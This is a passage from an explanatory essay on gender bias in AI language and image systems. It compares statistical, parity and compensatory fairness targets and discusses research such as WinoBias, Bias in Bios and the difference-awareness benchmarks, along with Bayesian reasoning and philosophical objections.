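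Developers therefore face a dilemma, because debiasing a model removes accurate information, some of it ethically useful, while leaving the bias in place risks spreading it further. Deery and Bailey don't think either choice is always right, but they generally prefer to leave the model alone and control its outputs.

The appropriate amount of control depends on the application. If someone says "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave", a speech-recognition system has to transcribe it and a translation system has to translate it. But a chatbot should never give it as its own answer to a question about wives.

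The dilemma arises only when accuracy causes the objectionable output, so it is less common than it may seem. An image generator that shows only female nurses isn't accurate, so its developer can add some men without facing the dilemma. Deery and Bailey judge word vectors mainly by how well they capture the way people use language. This is a different standard from matching labour statistics, because a model could describe newspaper English perfectly and still be wrong about what share of secretaries are women.

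### Four tasks and three targets

The three targets recommend different things for different tasks:

| Task | Statistical target | Parity target | Compensatory target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate women's share of American registered nurses | 87.3 per cent | 50 per cent | Below 50 per cent |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to when grammar settles it | Follow the grammar | Follow the grammar | Follow the grammar |
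| Find the surgeons in a set of biographies in which 14.6 per cent of surgeons are women | 14.6 per cent of those found are women | 50 per cent are women | Over 50 per cent are women |
| Draw one doctor of unspecified gender | A woman 46 per cent of the time | A woman 50 per cent of the time | A woman over 50 per cent of the time |

For the first task, only the statistical target gives a true answer. People who want equal numbers of women and men in nursing also need the true figure to know how far away that goal is. Word associations have a 0.90 correlation with the share of women in different American occupations, which suggests they can help estimate such shares when no official figures exist. For a current figure, a system should look up the labour statistics.

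### Pronouns with only one right answer

In the sentence "The nurse called the engineer and thanked him", "him" refers to the engineer, because the sentence would use "himself" or "herself" if the nurse were being thanked. "Her" would also refer to the engineer, so the share of engineers who are women is irrelevant to working out who was thanked.

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether programs can tell whom a pronoun refers to. Their test, WinoBias, covers 40 occupations and includes sentences where the pronoun fits the gender stereotype of the person's job and others where it goes against it. In some sentences grammar is enough to identify the person, while others require an understanding of the situation. The researchers tested a program based on hand-written rules, one based on many hand-chosen features and a neural network. On average,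 accuracy was 21.1 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

A second test, Winogender, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, another 2018 paper, introduced the test and found gender bias in three publicly available programs. The bias for each occupation was correlated with employment statistics; the programs had learned a real pattern in the workforce and applied it where it didn't belong.

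Translation systems have made the same mistake. Deery and Bailey translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back into English with Google Translate. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse", although the first still mentioned a brother.

The fix for the bias that WinoBias measures is some evidence against the awareness argument. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), 80 per cent of the people or things referred to by gendered pronouns in the usual training text were male. The WinoBias team added a copy of that text with the genders swapped, replaced people's names with neutral labels, and used debiased word vectors. This removed the gap without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary tests. Blinding the program to gender did almost no harm, but only because its single job didn't require any facts about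 the workforce. A chatbot has to resolve pronouns and also answer questions about who works as a nurse.

### Finding female surgeons

Judging an individual is harder, because the evidence is often incomplete. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained programs to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiters could use such a program to search for candidates.

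For each occupation, they compared true-positive rates, meaning the share of people in the job whom the program correctly recognised:

gap = true-positive rate for women − true-positive rate for men.

The simplest program, which only registered which words a biography contained, recognised 71 per cent of male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test, but their share of the surgeons it recognised was

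(14.6 × 0.545) ÷ (14.6 × 0.545 + 85.4 × 0.71) = 11.6 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this always happens when the under-represented gender has the lower true-positive rate. The losses can also accumulate. If a second program with the same true-positive rates searched only among the surgeons the first had found, women's share of the surgeons identified would fall to about 9 per cent.

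Here the statistical target coincides with equal treatment, because women make up 14.6 per cent of the recognised surgeons exactly when the program recognises women and men equally well. To recognise equal numbers of each, it would have to recognise female surgeons at 5.85 times the rate of male ones, so even if it found every woman, it could find only 17 per cent of the men. A recruiter who wants equal numbers would do better to find all the surgeons first and then openly choose the balance of women and men.

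The researchers also deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr". This shrank the gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy, but some gaps remained large and still tended to favour the majority gender in each occupation. A separate program used remaining clues such as "husband" and "women" to guess people's gender from the edited biographies. It was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

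De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a screen, where the sound of a musician's shoes can still reveal their gender. Deery and Bailey use the same screen as an example of controlling the effects of people's biases without changing the biases themselves. But the screen also works by blindness, since the panel can't see who is playing. The panel members keep their general knowledge about women and men. That combination suits hiring well, where a system can keep its information about groups while the developer withholds each applicant's gender.

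### When evidence should outweigh the group share

Even a program that uses accurate statistics correctly can miss more female surgeons than male ones. Suppose a hospital has 20 surgeons, 3 of them women, and 100 nurses, 87 of them women. A program has to decide from each person's biography whether they are a surgeon or a nurse. Bayes' rule gives

odds of being a surgeon = odds before reading the biography × likelihood ratio.

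The likelihood ratio is the probability that a surgeon has such a biography divided by the probability that a nurse does. We assume it is the same for women and men. Before the program reads anything, the odds that a woman is a surgeon rather than a nurse are 3 to 87, or 1 to 29. For a man, they are 17 to 13.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that a woman is a surgeon | Chance that a man is a surgeon |
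|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 3 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 100 | 78 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10,000 | 99.7 per cent | 99.99 per cent |

For a woman, the evidence outweighs the group share when the likelihood ratio is above 29. If a man and a woman have identical biographies with a ratio of 10, a program that picks the likelier job will call the man a surgeon and the woman a nurse. If the biographies mention a licence to perform surgery, the person's gender makes almost no difference. The pronoun programs failed because they gave the group share more weight than evidence that settled the question.

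Bayes' rule doesn't always justify ignoring group statistics when someone's gender is known. When other evidence about the person is weak, the most accurate guess treats women and men differently, and a developer has to decide whether equal treatment matters more than accuracy.

A developer who chooses equal treatment can use the group shares to remove the influence of those shares on the result. In the second row, dividing each person's final odds by the starting odds for their gender gives 10 for both. Multiplying 10 by the odds for the whole staff, 20 to 100, gives each person odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance of being a surgeon. The identical biographies now get the same result, although 67 per cent is too high for the woman and too low for the man. Hiding gender would achieve the same only if nothing else in the biographies revealed it.

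In hiring, the question is usually who would do the job better. An employer comparing two qualified surgeons already knows their occupation, and the fact that few surgeons are women isn't evidence that a qualified woman operates less well.

### What happens when models try to treat groups alike

For the proposal to work, a model must recognise when group differences matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half required the model to distinguish between groups, and the other half to treat them alike.

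Wang and colleagues' descriptive questions, such as which group is over-represented in an occupation, have factual answers. Their normative questions depend on values. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, or no additional effort for either. The answer they count as correct favours Black Americans, who are under-represented in that job. They say this assumes affirmative action is justified, and that people with other values may prefer a different test.

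They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike).

In late 2024, the researchers tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the researchers' own tests. One likely reason is that a model that never distinguishes between groups could do well on 32 of the 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed.

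They then gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, such as to answer as if the question had mentioned no protected characteristics. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. An instruction about fair behaviour had changed the model's answer to a factual question, which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wanted to avoid.

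This doesn't show that training has the same effect. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and both difference awareness and contextual awareness improved. Instructing models to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have.

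Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to judge those differences and answer in one step. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the groups should be treated alike before answering the question. On the normative questions alone, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

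However, a model can raise that score by distinguishing between groups more often. On the affirmative-action questions, eight of the ten models decided in the first step that over 96 per cent of the questions required distinguishing between groups, when only half did. On two of the other three tests, giving the models the correct first-step answer barely changed their final choices. So asking a model to think in two steps doesn't ensure that it uses the first step in the second.

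### Knowledge that leaks into action

The separation is easiest to picture in a system where a program uses a separate table of word vectors. A chatbot has no such boundary, because the same training that lets it answer that most nurses are women also makes "she" more likely when it writes a story about a nurse. In hiring tests, gender has affected chatbots' decisions even when it didn't appear in their written reasoning.

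Training a model to recognise group differences can change how it talks about groups. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether a question requires distinguishing between groups. Its accuracy rose from 39.0 to 68.8 per cent, mainly because it got much better at recognising when groups should be treated alike. But the first stage of training also made some of its explanations more harmful. In one example, the model correctly accepted that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

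Pan and colleagues then trained the model on safer explanations for such cases, which reduced the number of cases by 72.6 per cent and preserved the gain in accuracy. The questions cover religion, race and age as well as gender, so the results don't show how strong the effect is for gender alone. But they suggest that developers can reduce leakage without removing the model's knowledge that groups differ.

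Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments also suggest that what a model knows can be separated from what it does. Editing a model's activations nearly eliminated gender gaps in its decisions without necessarily erasing gender from the model. Developers can also make this separation outside the model. A chatbot could look up employment figures when a user asks for them, and a separate program could remove gender from applications before the chatbot scores them. Developers would still need to test whether remaining clues to gender in the applications affect the scores.

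### Can the knowledge itself be wrong?

Two philosophers raise deeper problems for anyone who wants to keep accurate information about groups without treating individuals unfairly. They write about people, but their arguments also apply to a proposal based on human self-control.

Tamar Szabó Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) describes a dinner that the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted at a Washington club, where a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. Few of the club's members were Black, so a Black man there was more likely than a white man to be an attendant. Gendler argues that people in a society with such racial disparities face a dilemma. They can ignore base rates (how common something is in a group) and be less accurate, or absorb them and risk acting on stereotypes unless they make a constant effort not to.

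Bayes' rule solves part of this problem. By Franklin's account, all the attendants wore uniforms and he didn't, so the woman had strong evidence that he wasn't an attendant. Her assumption was inaccurate as well as insulting. But the dilemma remains when evidence is weak, as in the case of the woman in the hospital, where the likelihood ratio is 10. Developers have an advantage over Gendler's conflicted person because they can hide gender from a program or cancel its effect on a score, which people can't reliably do with their own thoughts.

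Rima Basu argues that a belief about a person can wrong them, even if the evidence supports it and the believer never acts on it. Deery and Bailey quote her example of a place where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator that someone works there. If Basu is right, controlling what a program does may not be enough, because it may already have done something wrong when it concludes from gender alone that a woman in a hospital is a nurse.

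One reply is that "most nurses are women" is a fact about a group, not a belief about any particular woman. Another is that assigning a probability to something isn't the same as concluding it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) makes a similar distinction for people, who can consider a generalisation about race likely to be true of someone without taking it for granted. A program could likewise calculate a 97 per cent chance that a woman is a nurse but still write "member of staff" until it has better evidence. It is also unclear whether current programs have beliefs in Basu's sense. Her argument is about what people owe one another, so it may apply more directly to a program's developer than to the program.

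### When the picture is the act

When someone asks an image generator for a doctor and gives no other details, the generator acts by drawing a woman or a man. There is no real person to identify correctly, no evidence to weigh with Bayes' rule and no later decision to control. Even if the generator represents women's share of doctors perfectly, it can draw a woman 46 per cent of the time to match that share, half the time or more often. The same choice arises when a chatbot writes a story about a doctor.

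Wang and colleagues didn't include tasks that leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. By their count, more than half of the existing fairness tests they reviewed don't specify this. They suggest letting users choose, as Google Translate does when it offers both a feminine and a masculine translation.

Deery and Bailey discuss a similar case, in which Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show more women. They share the worry that such changes can hide inequality, but they doubt that their dilemma fully applies here, because the search results may not have been accurate before the change.

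An image generator could mislead people less by stating the real figure next to the picture. For example, it could draw a female chief executive and add that 31 per cent of American chief executives are women. But people often share pictures without their captions, and the developer still has to choose between matching the real figure and showing equal numbers of men and women. That choice hardly matters for doctors, where the targets are 46 and 50 per cent, but it does for nurses, where they are far apart.
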